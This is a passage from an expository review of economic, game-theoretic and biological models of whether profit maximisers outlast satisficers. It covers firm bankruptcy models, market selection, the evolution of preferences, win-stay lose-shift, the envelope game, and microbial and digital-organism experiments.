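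The firm's capital can never exceed that amount, and a long enough run of losses would bankrupt the firm from any lower level. The chance of such a run in a given year is at least some fixed positive number p. The chance of lasting n years is then at most (1 − p)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the firm is certain to fail eventually.

Dutta and Radner also let managers choose among activities with different averages and variances. A profit maximiser close to bankruptcy picks the activity with the highest ratio of average to variance, just as a manager who cared only about survival would. Close to b\*, it picks the activity with the highest average, whatever the variance.

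### The firm that keeps something back

Now suppose that a firm pays out a fixed amount w each year, whatever its capital. If w is less than m, it fails with probability

exp(−2(m − w)y/s),

where y is its starting capital. With average earnings of 1, a payout of 0.5, a variance of 4 and capital of 4, the chance of ruin is exp(−1), or about 37%. The other 63% of such firms never fail, whereas every profit maximiser does.

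This firm's capital grows by an average of $0.5 million a year, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. Ignoring bankruptcy, the firm would have an average of $54 million after 100 years, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Most of the danger therefore comes early. Starting with $8 million instead of $4 million lowers the chance of ruin to 14%. If the firm starts with $4 million but raises its payout to $0.9 million a year, the chance of ruin rises to 82%. A firm that pays out its full average earnings is certain to fail eventually.

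A steady payer first has to attract investors. At 5% interest, its expected payouts are worth $7.3 million today, compared with $14.9 million for the maximiser. If starting up costs another, unrecoverable $1 million, investors put in $5 million altogether. The steady payer then offers them $1.46 of value per dollar, while the maximiser can offer $2.99. Investors who can get $1.40 per dollar elsewhere will fund either firm, but those who can get $2.99 will refuse the steady payer.

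Whether a firm can attract capital without maximising depends on how much firms differ in productivity. If the best opportunities are scarce, investors who cannot get into them have to accept less, so an entrepreneur with an unusually productive firm can meet the market's terms without maximising. Dutta and Radner consider this the normal case. In their example, such an entrepreneur takes no personal income and pays investors a fraction of what a maximiser would pay, at the same times. With a market return of $1.40, the fraction is about 47%. The rest stays in the firm, which may still have money when the maximiser would have gone bankrupt. From then on, the firm pays a fixed amount below its average earnings and has some chance of surviving for ever. But if there are enough equally productive maximisers to absorb all the available funds, only maximisers get money, and all of them eventually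 fail.

### How long failure takes

Certain failure can be very slow. Under the maximiser's policy, the expected time to failure is

a(1 − exp(−2my/s)) − y/m, with a = (s/2m²) exp(2mb\*/s).

It grows exponentially with b\*, which depends on the interest rate. The following figures are for the same firm, starting with the same $4 million.

| Interest rate | b\*, in $ million | Average time to failure |
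|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.2 | about 3,460 years |
| 5% | 8.4 | about 110 years |
| 10% | 5.7 | about 26 years |

The maximiser builds a large reserve when the interest rate is low, because its owners lose little by waiting. If the rate is high, it pays out early and soon fails. The maximiser is also safer than the steady payer at first, because it pays nothing while it is poor.

| Chance of still trading, at 5% interest | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
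|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximiser | 85% | 75% | 61% | 40% | 17% |
| Steady payer | 72% | 66% | 64% | 63% | 63% |

The steady payer moves ahead only after about 44 years, so business records covering a few decades could easily show the opposite of the long-run result.

New firms slow the change further. Dutta and Radner prove that if new firms enter every period, the number of profit maximisers stays roughly level while firms that never fail accumulate, so the maximisers' share tends to zero. In the example, if one firm of each kind starts up every year, the number of maximisers eventually levels off at about 110, while the number of steady payers keeps rising by about 0.63 a year. The steady payers outnumber the maximisers after roughly 80 years, but maximisers still make up about 15% of firms after 1,000 years and about 2% after 10,000. This assumes that the market has room for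 ever more firms and that their prospects stay the same.

### Refinancing, takeovers and copying

In practice, a failing firm may be able to raise more money. In the example, a bankrupt maximiser given a fresh $4 million would again have expected payouts worth $14.9 million, so a rescue would make sense even if fees and other costs came to $10 million. Dutta and Radner accept that a maximiser can keep surviving this way as long as refinancing stays affordable, but they argue that the cost may rise with each rescue until closing the firm becomes the better choice.

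Takeovers threaten the cautious firm instead. Once a firm that pays its investors steadily has built up $54 million in reserves, its policy is worth only about $10 million to them. A buyer who switched to the profit-maximising policy could take out $45.6 million at once and still own a firm worth $20 million. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their main model, but they suggest that an expensive takeover battle would protect cautious managers, and that even a cheaper one might limit their reserves without eliminating them.

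Any fixed limit on reserves makes eventual failure certain again. But a firm that paid out nothing until it had $20 million, and then paid out everything above that, would last about 38,000 years on average. In practice, the size of the reserve matters more than whether eventual failure is certain.

The maximisers' prospects also depend on how easily others can copy the best firms. If anyone could reproduce the most productive firm immediately and without limit, investors would never accept less than the maximum return. Dutta and Radner show that, in their model, any delay in copying lets some non-maximisers obtain funds.

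The assumption of decreasing returns also matters because it rules out a firm that can lend its reserve at the full market rate of interest. Waiting would cost the owners of such a firm nothing, so a maximiser would have no reason to stop at b\*.

### Satisficers or savers?

The steady payer resembles a satisficer because it settles on a payout that investors find good enough and doesn't try to raise it. But the money it keeps helps it survive, rather than its willingness to settle. If another manager were also content with a payout of $0.5 million, but worked less hard and let average earnings fall to that level, the firm would accumulate nothing on average and would be certain to fail.

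Some of the surviving firms may be maximising something other than profit. A manager who wanted the highest chance of survival would never make a payout and would always choose the activity with the best ratio of average to variance. In the example, this lowers the chance of ruin to 14%, though no investor would willingly fund such a firm. An empire-builder who wanted the largest possible reserve would also do well. Dutta and Radner leave open what the firms that don't maximise profit want, and stress that they may be maximising some other goal. Their result favours firms that retain earnings, whether those firms are satisficing, seeking survival or building the largest reserve.

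Dutta and Radner also mention an earlier model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that aim to survive make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

### Selection without chance

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found a much better outcome for maximisers in an economy without random shocks. Each firm has one owner, who spends part of its revenue and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. At first the model has no lending or outside investment, so a firm can grow only from its own earnings. A maximiser in this model is a firm that gets the most revenue its technology allows from a given amount of capital.

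If two owners are equally patient and one firm earns a consistently higher return, the other firm's share of capital shrinks toward zero, even if it never goes bankrupt. Suppose both owners reinvest the same fraction of revenue, and one firm gets back 1.05 for each unit invested while the other gets 1.04. If the firms start with equal capital, the second has about 38% as much as the first after 100 periods, and less than 1% after 500.

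However, a less efficient firm can win if its owner is more patient and reinvests more. If the more efficient firm earns 1.05 per unit of capital and its owner reinvests 95% of revenue, its capital shrinks (0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975). If the other firm earns 1.04 and its owner reinvests 97%, its capital grows (0.97 × 1.04 = 1.0088), so the less efficient firm takes over.

Even when all owners are equally patient and all firms maximise, the market may not settle at the equilibrium that economists usually assume. Blume and Easley give an example with two goods that people like to consume together and two firms that each make mostly one of them. If the first firm has too much capital, it produces too much of its good, the price falls sharply, and it loses capital to the second firm, which then overproduces. If making 1% more of one good relative to the other lowers its relative price by less than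 about 2.5%, the swings fade. If prices are more sensitive, capital keeps moving back and forth between the firms, and at still higher sensitivity the pattern can become chaotic.

Blume and Easley then add two firms that make a more balanced mix of the goods but waste inputs. The two specialists together could produce more of both goods than either newcomer from the same inputs. Yet in simulations, only the two wasteful firms survive when 1% more output lowers the relative price by about 8.6% or more. This is because survival depends on the product of a firm's returns over the whole cycle, and the swings hurt the specialists more. If the specialists merged and divided their capital sensibly, the wasteful firms would disappear. So selection can favour the better of two comparable firms and still leave an industry using wasteful methods.

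Outside investors do not necessarily correct this. If they all foresee prices correctly, inefficient firms get no money and there are none for selection to remove. If some investors are wrong, they may keep inefficient firms in business. In one example, a mistaken investor always puts 12.5% of their money into a firm that produces 20% less than an otherwise identical rival. A second investor, who expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94% of it. Blume and Easley chose this investor's rule for dividing money between the efficient firms to illustrate the possibility, and other rules give better results. An investor who could also predict the effects of other people's mistakes would do well, but Blume and Easley consider such foresight unrealistic.

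### Why the two models disagree

The results conflict partly because "maximising profit" refers to different decisions in the two models. Blume and Easley's maximiser gets as much revenue as possible out of its capital, and its owner's patience determines how much it pays out. Dutta and Radner's maximiser also chooses how much to pay out, and these payouts cause it to fail. A firm trying to survive in their model would still gain from higher average earnings at the same variance, so both models favour efficient production. Dutta and Radner note that if profit meant earnings, as it did in Nelson and Winter's earlier theory, a fully rational version of that theory would favour profit maximisers.

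The models also differ in their returns to capital. In Blume and Easley's model, a firm that doubles all its inputs doubles its output, so it can keep growing by reinvesting. Dutta and Radner assume decreasing returns, which give their maximiser a reason to stop growing. A firm that stops growing can then fail by chance, because it has to close if its capital reaches zero. Without chance, a maximiser in their model no longer needs a reserve, but highly productive firms can still attract investors without paying out all their earnings.

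The two papers also measure success differently, Dutta and Radner by the number of surviving firms and Blume and Easley by shares of capital. Blume and Easley conjecture that, under uncertainty, selection would favour policies with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, a counterpart of the Kelly rule. Neither paper settles what happens when firms with uncertain earnings also compete for customers. Dutta and Radner report that, in preliminary work on such competition, profit maximisers were neither sure to outlast other firms nor sure to fail.

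### A firm without competitors

Selection weakens further when a firm has no rivals. In Blume and Easley's model, if two firms are each the only producer of some good and their owners are equally patient, neither firm can disappear, however badly it is run. As a badly run firm's output shrinks, the price of its good rises until the firm earns a high return despite its poor management.

Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, studied a monopolist that misjudges the future. The firm has to buy its inputs in advance, under contracts that deliver them only if a particular event occurs. An ice-cream monopolist, for example, might underestimate the chance of hot weather and arrange too little cream for hot days. The monopolist's profits fall as its beliefs become less accurate, but they stay positive in the long run unless those beliefs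 become extremely inaccurate, because customers cannot buy from anyone else.

Once rivals enter, the original firm's profit almost certainly falls to zero over time if its predictions are inaccurate and at least one rival's are accurate. The accurate firm invests more for the events that tend to happen, and eventually has the market to itself. Leoni makes survival easy for the monopolist by assuming that it has no fixed costs and never makes a loss on the inputs it uses. A railway or a power company with heavy fixed costs could go bankrupt from bad forecasts even without rivals.

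## Models in which rivals react to an agent's goals

In the models of market selection, no firm changes its plans because of what a rival wants, but when only a few agents interact, they take each other's goals into account. An agent that wants something other than payoff can then end up with a higher payoff than one that wants only payoff.

### A firm that likes to sell

Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to produce. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. If both firms maximise profit in this way, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither firm can gain by changing only its own output.

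Now suppose that firm 1 values each unit it sells at 1/4 more than the money it brings in, perhaps because its managers enjoy running a large company. Its preferred output becomes (5/4 − q₂)/2. Firm 2 knows this and still cares only about profit. In the new equilibrium, firm 1 produces 1/2, firm 2 cuts its output to 1/4, and the price falls to 1/4. Firm 1 earns 1/8, more than it earned as a profit maximiser, and firm 2 earns 1/16.

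Firm 1 gains because firm 2 reduces its output. If firm 2 had stayed at 1/3, the price would have fallen to 1/6 and the extra output would have lowered firm 1's profit to 1/12. The gain also depends on firm 1 really caring about something besides profit. Once firm 2 has reduced its output to 1/4, a firm interested only in profit would cut its own to 3/8 and earn 9/64, slightly more than 1/8. A rival that foresaw this cut would not have reduced its output so far.

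If firm 1 adds a bonus e to the value of each unit, its profit is (1 + 2e)(1 − e)/9. Profit rises from 1/9 with no bonus to a peak at e = 1/4, then falls back to 1/9 at e = 1/2, so the bonus raises profit only when it is below 1/2. At e = 1, firm 1 has the whole market and earns nothing.

If selection acts on Firm 2's goal as well as Firm 1's, each firm's bonus settles at 1/5. Both firms then produce 0.4 and earn 0.08, which is 28% less than each of two profit maximisers would earn. But a firm that went back to maximising profit while its rival kept the bonus would earn only 0.071.

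Firm 1 could also earn its 1/8 by always producing 1/2, whatever its rival does. But when two such firms compete, the price is zero and neither firm earns anything. Two firms that each have a bonus of 1/4 reduce output in response to each other, and each still earns about 0.069.

### What holds in almost every game

Economists call this field the evolution of preferences. Agents choose according to their goals, but their actual payoffs determine how fast those goals spread. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) generalises the two-firm result. Each agent in its model maximises its actual payoff plus a bias, such as altruism, overconfidence or a wish for status. The bias can be positive, negative or zero, and negative altruism, for example, is spite.

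Their theorem covers almost every game and almost every family of biases. Against an unbiased opponent, some non-zero strength of the bias earns more than no bias. And if types with higher payoffs always grow faster than types with lower ones, the population never converges on pure payoff maximisers.

The proof compares two effects of a very small bias. With a bonus of 0.01, firm 1 produces about 0.0067 more than before. If firm 2 had kept its output the same, this would have reduced firm 1's profit by only about 0.00004, because small changes in output barely affect profit when it is near its maximum. But firm 2 cuts its output by about 0.0033, and the resulting higher price adds about 0.0011 to firm 1's profit, some 25 times the loss. For a small enough bias, the loss is always negligible compared with the effect of the rival's response, unless that effect is zero. If the response is harmful,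 a bias in the opposite direction helps.

The theorem assumes that actions, such as how much to produce, vary continuously, that payoffs change smoothly with those actions, and that equilibrium choices do not lie at the edge of what is possible. Every strength of bias must also be present at the start. The players must also reach an equilibrium that reflects their actual goals, most simply because they can observe each other's goals.

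In a family of games described by a few numbers, "almost every game" means that the exceptions take up no volume. Heifetz and colleagues study one such family, in which a number b between −1 and 1 measures how strongly each player's action affects the other's return. The only exception is b = 0, when the players do not affect each other. The set of all smooth games has no natural measure of volume, so Heifetz and colleagues use a substitute called prevalence. Roughly, this means that if one starts from any game and any bias and alters both slightly at random in a suitable way, the probability of landing on an exception is zero.

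The exceptions are not necessarily rare in economic life. A wheat farmer among a hundred thousand others is very close to b = 0, and no competitor will plant less because this farmer loves a big harvest. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the surviving bias, which may be too small to notice.

### When rivals cannot see the goal

If firm 2 cannot tell what firm 1 wants, and most firms in the population maximise profit, firm 2 will go on producing 1/3. With a bonus of 1/4, firm 1 then produces 11/24 and earns about 0.095, which is 14% less than a profit maximiser would earn. Several groups of economists, including Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that payoff maximisation is evolutionarily stable when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences.

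The effect of partial visibility depends on the kind of information. Suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's goal in one encounter out of ten and otherwise assumes firm 1 is a profit maximiser. If firm 1 knows in each encounter whether firm 2 has seen its goal, its most profitable bonus is about 0.022 instead of 0.25, and this bonus raises its average profit by about 0.1 per cent. A bias survives in this example, but it is barely noticeable.

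Dekel and colleagues also found that even a rare signal can upset some equilibria, provided it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, found that when signals are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who deviated alone would do worse) is evolutionarily stable, no matter how often players receive the signals. Occasionally seeing a rival's goals clearly can therefore matter more than constantly receiving vague signals about them. Heifetz and colleagues found that biases survive in one example with noisy signals, but the noise had a fixed limit, so players could still tell a sufficiently biased opponent from an unbiased one.

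A player can make a goal visible by hiring someone who has it. For example, an owner who cares only about profit can appoint a manager whose published contract includes a bonus for each unit sold. Heifetz and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, in almost every strategic interaction a player benefits from hiring a delegate with different preferences. The owner in this example is still a profit maximiser, so the success of managers who pursue sales does not show that the owners share that goal.

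Agents that pursue a goal also compete with agents that decide in simpler ways. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* lowers a strategy's payoff according to the mental effort it requires. In a single game, this penalty favours an agent that always takes one fixed action. Across many different games, an agent with a separate rule for each must store many rules. If the penalty for storing them is large enough, maximising one goal that includes other people's welfare becomes stable again.

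### Harming a rival more than oneself

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, found another way for profit maximisers to lose, which doesn't require rivals to notice a firm's goals. In reply to Friedman, he argued that a firm with market power can act spitefully, giving up some profit and lowering its own chance of survival but lowering its competitors' chances more.

In the two-firm market, if firm 1 produces 1/2 while firm 2 stays at 1/3, the price falls to 1/6, firm 1 earns 1/12 and firm 2 earns 1/18. Firm 1's profit has fallen by 1/36 and firm 2's by twice as much. If a bank renews only the more profitable firm's loan, firm 1 survives. The difference between the two profits is (q₁ − q₂)(1 − q₁ − q₂), which firm 1 maximises by producing 1/2 whatever firm 2 does. If both firms produce 1/2, the price is zero and neither makes any profit.

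Spite stops being an advantage when selection depends on how a firm's profit compares with those of many firms it cannot hurt. Suppose there are 1,000 separate markets with two firms each. A firm that produces 1/2 still harms its one rival, but the other 1,998 firms still earn 1/9 each, which is more than the spiteful firm earns. The firm would earn more than the average only if its extra output were below about 0.00017. So hurting competitors can succeed in a small, closed industry and fail in a large economy.

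### Win-stay, lose-shift

Satisficing can also influence how a partner behaves, most clearly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score more than two who keep defecting.

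A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats their last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. This is a satisficing rule with an aspiration level between 1 and 3. If two players who follow it have been cooperating and one makes a mistake, they are both cooperating again within two rounds.

| Round | First player | Second player | Payoffs | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 | Both stay |
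| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 and 0 | First stays, second shifts |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 | Both shift |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 | Both stay |

The best-known rule for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. It did very well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But after one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake, and they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

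Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, simulated mutation and selection among many strategies and found that win-stay, lose-shift was more robust than tit-for-tat. It corrects mistakes, and it also exploits players who always cooperate. If it defects against such a player by accident and receives a payoff of 5, it keeps defecting. This protects the population by stopping unconditional cooperators from spreading. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, and defectors who arrive later can easily exploit them.

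Constant defectors exploit win-stay, lose-shift in turn. Against a constant defector, a win-stay, lose-shift player gets 0 for cooperating, shifts to defecting and gets 1, then shifts back to cooperating. It averages about 0.5, while the defector averages about 3. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* analyses this contest with a small rate of error. Win-stay, lose-shift earns 2.995 against itself and 0.504 against a constant defector. A constant defector earns 2.999 against win-stay, lose-shift and 1.003 against another defector. Defectors therefore earn more in any mixture of the two strategies and take over.

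The result changes if cooperation is more productive. Suppose cooperating costs c and gives the partner a benefit b. Two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift then earn b − c per round each, while a constant defector paired with one of them gets b every other round, or b/2 on average. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, the rule is a Nash equilibrium when b is at least 2c. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, players who both follow the rule earn 2 per round each, and the defector earns 1.5. If the benefit is only 1.5, they earn 0.5 each and the defector earns 0.75. Even when b is at least 2c, a single player following the rule among constant defectors earns less than they do, so the rule needs enough players who follow it to become established.

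The same rule no longer repairs mistakes if the players move in turn and each compares its own last move with the partner's reply. After one mistake, the moves repeat the sequence defect, defect, cooperate. In the simulations of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players using the rule scored 106.5, compared with 190 for two unconditional cooperators. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that among rules based only on the last round, stable cooperation in such a game requires some randomness, because a player has to cooperate with a certain probability after both have defected.

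This success comes against short-sighted maximisers, who defect because defecting gives a higher payoff in the current round. A maximiser who looked further ahead and knew the partner's rule would also keep cooperating whenever b is at least 2c.

### Where the aspiration level sits

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration level of 2 suits the game well, but others don't. At a level of 0.5, mutual defection is good enough, so a single mistake leads two players to defect until both make a mistake in the same round. At a level of 4, mutual cooperation falls short, so the players alternate between both cooperating and both defecting, and average 2 per round.

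*Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with voluntary participation* finds a similar middle range in a larger model, where players may also stay out of the game. Players rarely change strategy when their aspiration level is 0.5 or lower. Between 0.5 and 0.75, nearly all players can end up cooperating, even when the temptation to defect is strong. Above 0.75, cooperators, defectors and those who stay out displace one another in an endless cycle.

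A player can also adjust its aspiration level with experience. Suppose that after each round the level moves a tenth of the way towards the payoff just received. Two players who have long cooperated will have levels close to 3. If one of them defects by mistake, the pair recovers as before, because the mistaken player's level rises to about 3.2 and then drops to just below 3 after the round of mutual defection.

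The same adjustment limits the player's losses against a constant defector. Starting from a level of 3, the player cooperates eight times in the first fifteen rounds and gets nothing for it. By then its level has fallen to 0.98, so a payoff of 1 is good enough and it defects from then on. A player with a fixed level of 2 would cooperate every other round indefinitely.

But while an adjustable aspiration level makes a satisficer harder to exploit, it also makes it more likely to get stuck with a low payoff, because the adjusted player has learned to expect little. If two players with this history meet and both begin by defecting, each gets 1. That satisfies them both, so neither has a reason to try anything else, even though each could be getting 3.

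### Cooperating without looking

People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to read a draft more than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a model called the envelope game. In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the size of the temptation to defect, which is usually low but occasionally high. Player 1 chooses whether to look inside, and then whether to cooperate or defect. Player 2 sees both choices and either leaves or stays. If player 2 stays, there is another round with probability w.

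Suppose cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 per round and w is 0.9, so a lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each. When player 1 defects, player 2 loses 6, and player 1 gets 4 in 80% of rounds and 20 in the rest, an average of 7.2. The table lists player 1's total payoff first and player 2's second.

| Player 1's policy | Player 2 leaves if player 1 looks | Player 2 leaves if player 1 defects |
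|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Look, then cooperate anyway | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 |
| Look, and cooperate if the temptation is low | 4.8 and −0.4 | 17.1 and −1.4 |
| Always defect | 7.2 and −6 | 7.2 and −6 |

A partner who judges player 1 only by actions loses out, because player 1 can look at the size of the temptation, cooperate while it is low and defect when it is high. If the partner instead leaves as soon as player 1 looks, player 1 does best by never looking, since the relationship is worth 10 and the average temptation is only 7.2. If player 1 could look without being punished, cooperation would last only if the relationship were worth more than the largest temptation, 20. Not looking makes cooperation possible when the relationship is worth between 7.2 and 20.

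Hoffman and colleagues also let both populations evolve from random starting mixtures. Cooperation without looking emerged under the conditions the theory predicts, though some populations ended in universal defection. With the numbers above, cooperation without looking is stable only if at least 58% of partners leave when a player looks. Otherwise, players who look and defect only when the temptation is high will do better.

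The economist Robert Frank earlier explained love as a visible commitment that removes the option of leaving later. Critics objected that people could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that nobody can weigh the costs while appearing not to, since hesitation and questions often reveal that a person is calculating. In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) find a similar advantage for not looking without repeated rounds, because people who don't look are more attractive as partners.

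The same reasoning may explain the appeal of principled people. A politician who took up a cause when it became popular may drop it when its popularity fades, which gives supporters of other causes reason to be wary too. But Hoffman and colleagues think that voters want politicians to ignore only the consequences for themselves, such as losing an election, and still consider harm to others, such as deaths in a war.

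The principle may benefit no one. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people contribute to a common project because it later earns them trust, and they would contribute even if the project had no public benefit, as with some displays of loyalty. Devotion to a principle can therefore persist despite the sacrifices it requires, because potential partners judge the person by it.

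The player who never looks is not a satisficer, because it has no aspiration level and does not search. It does not maximise within the round either, since it ignores free information about its options. But never looking is the policy that earns player 1 the most against a partner who leaves after a look, so a maximiser who could choose its habits in advance would choose it. The model therefore favours commitment, and it favours maximisers only if they can commit themselves and others can see that they have.

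Devotion to a single value is not necessarily a commitment of this kind. A movement that will do whatever most advances its cause will betray an ally if the gain is large enough, and an ally who understands this has the same reason to leave that player 2 has. A movement that refuses to weigh loyalty against possible gains is a safer partner, but it has to let some large opportunities pass. The benefit of loyalty also depends on the relationship lasting. If the chance of another round fell from 90% to 85%, the relationship would be worth about 6.7, less than the average temptation of 7.2, and player 1 would do better to defect in the first round without opening the envelope.

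## Experiments and field studies on organisms and people

In each model so far, the modeller chose how an agent's results determined the number of copies of its strategy. Researchers can observe this process in microbes and self-copying computer programs, because hundreds of generations pass within months. These experiments can test whether the type that grows fastest now will still be there later, which is an assumption behind many arguments for maximising. They cannot compare a maximiser with a satisficer, because neither microbes nor these programs have goals.

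### Slow copiers that tolerate errors

Avida is a software platform in which short programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Copying errors occasionally change an instruction, and descendants inherit the change. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues took 40 ancestral programs and let each evolve in two separate populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete. The faster one won at low mutation rates, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won once mutations were frequent enough.

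Suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1, but four-fifths of mutations ruin the fast program and only two-fifths ruin the slow one. If mutations occur independently, at an average of U per copy, the fast program leaves 1.5e^(−0.8U) working copies in that time and the slow one leaves e^(−0.4U). At half a mutation per copy, the fast program leaves more working copies, 1.01 to the slow one's 0.82. At two mutations per copy, it leaves fewer, 0.30 to 0.45. The two are equal when e^(0.4U) = 1.5, at about one mutation per copy, and the slow program does better above that rate.

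Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". On a map where height shows copying speed and similar programs sit side by side, the fast program stands on a sharp peak and the slow one on a low plateau, where a step in any direction lowers speed only slightly. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating this as the opposite of survival of the fittest. When mutations are common, tolerating them is part of fitness, just as copying speed is. The slow program in the example wins because it leaves more working copies, so maximising speed would be maximising the wrong thing.

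Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, reran the 12 contests at six mutation rates, with six repeats of each. They confirmed that slower programs can win, but found that the turning point depends on how a contest starts. Wilke's team had given the programs in each pair the same starting priorities for processor time in every contest. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities at random each time, the average turning point rose from about 1.4 mutations per copy to about 2.0, and one pair showed no clear pattern. RNA viruses mutate unusually fast, but usually have about one mutation per copy or fewer. If the programs are a fair guide to viruses, the effect would need more mutations than most viruses could survive.

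Mutation-tolerant types can also lose. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes simulations in which populations on steep peaks beat populations on flat ground in every pairing but one, although both kinds had similar overall replication rates. The one steep population that lost was close to the mutation rate at which it would have broken down.

### Bacteria that started behind

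Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* evolving for more than 50,000 generations, freezing samples along the way. For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived a sample from generation 500 of one population, which contained several competing types. By generation 1,500, only the descendants of one type survived.

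The team compared two clones of the eventual winners with two clones of the eventual losers. All four were 13% to 23% fitter than the original ancestor, but the winners were 6.3% less fit than the losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the winners would have died out within about 350 more generations.

The winners might simply have been lucky. To test this, Woods and colleagues started 10 new populations from each of the four clones and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted in the original population. The first helpful mutation to spread raised fitness more in the winners' lines, but they were still about 4.5% less fit than the losers' lines. By the end, the winners' lines were 2.1% fitter on average, although some were still less fit than some of the losers' lines.

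The losers had an early mutation that improved their growth but made later changes to a regulatory gene, *spoT*, of little or no benefit. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 lines and in none of the losers' 20. The winners did not mutate faster. Four sequenced lines from each side had gained 16 and 15 mutations.

These bacteria's mutations arose by chance and happened to leave a useful path open, so the bacteria were not holding back for later gains. The evidence also comes from four clones in a single population, which the team chose knowing which type had won. Population size mattered too, because in a large population rival lines can each collect several helpful mutations before any one line takes over. In a small one, the losers' early lead might have been enough for them to win.

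Current growth usually predicts which competitor will win. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness largely, though not entirely, predicted long-term outcomes.

Selection can also favour the ability to adapt. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* compete to survive while repeatedly switching between two states. According to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, one lineage evolved a short, repetitive stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked like a switch, so its members could adapt repeatedly. The sequence was useful because the bacteria had to keep making the same two changes. If the environment had stayed in one state, the sequence would have kept producing poorly suited mutants.

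### Bacteria that hedge

The animals in Brennan and Lo's model survived by dividing themselves between the valley and the plateau. Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, saw a similar strategy evolve in two of 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They grew the bacteria in broth for up to 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken vessels. At the end of each round, they spread the cells on plates and started the next round from a single colony that looked different from the previous founder, so a lineage had to keep changing its appearance to survive.

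For eight rounds, the lines changed their appearance through new mutations. In the ninth, two of them produced bacteria that switched at random between growing with and without a thick capsule, and so formed two kinds of colony. Both lines kept switching for the remaining seven rounds. Control lines, which had to keep their original appearance, never evolved this switching.

In the line that the team sequenced, the last of nine mutations caused the switching. The same mutation caused switching in the original ancestor but reduced its growth. In the switcher's immediate predecessor, it increased growth in still broth, which helped the new type become common enough for the team to notice. When the team repeated one round many times, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts starting from the predecessor and in none of 138 starting from the ancestor.

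The switcher persisted because its appearance kept changing. When Beaumont and colleagues repeated the selection but stopped counting its switched colonies as new, other types drove it to extinction every time. The switcher also depended on the restart from a single colony, which removed all its competitors. The researchers write that faster-growing bacteria that did not switch would otherwise have eliminated it.

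This experiment favoured hedging unusually strongly, because the experimenters destroyed the most common type in every round and protected the survivor from rivals. An immune system that learns to recognise the most common form of a microbe can have a similar effect. Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, describe simulations in which rare switchers spread under looser versions of both rules, even when they grow more slowly than their rivals. But they call the explanation of the original experiment "not proven", and firm experimental evidence of bet-hedging in general "remarkably scant".

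### Seeds that wait

Desert annuals live for one season and survive bad years as seeds in the soil. Only some of the seeds germinate each year. Those that stay dormant miss the chance to reproduce in a good year, but they may be the only survivors of a drought.

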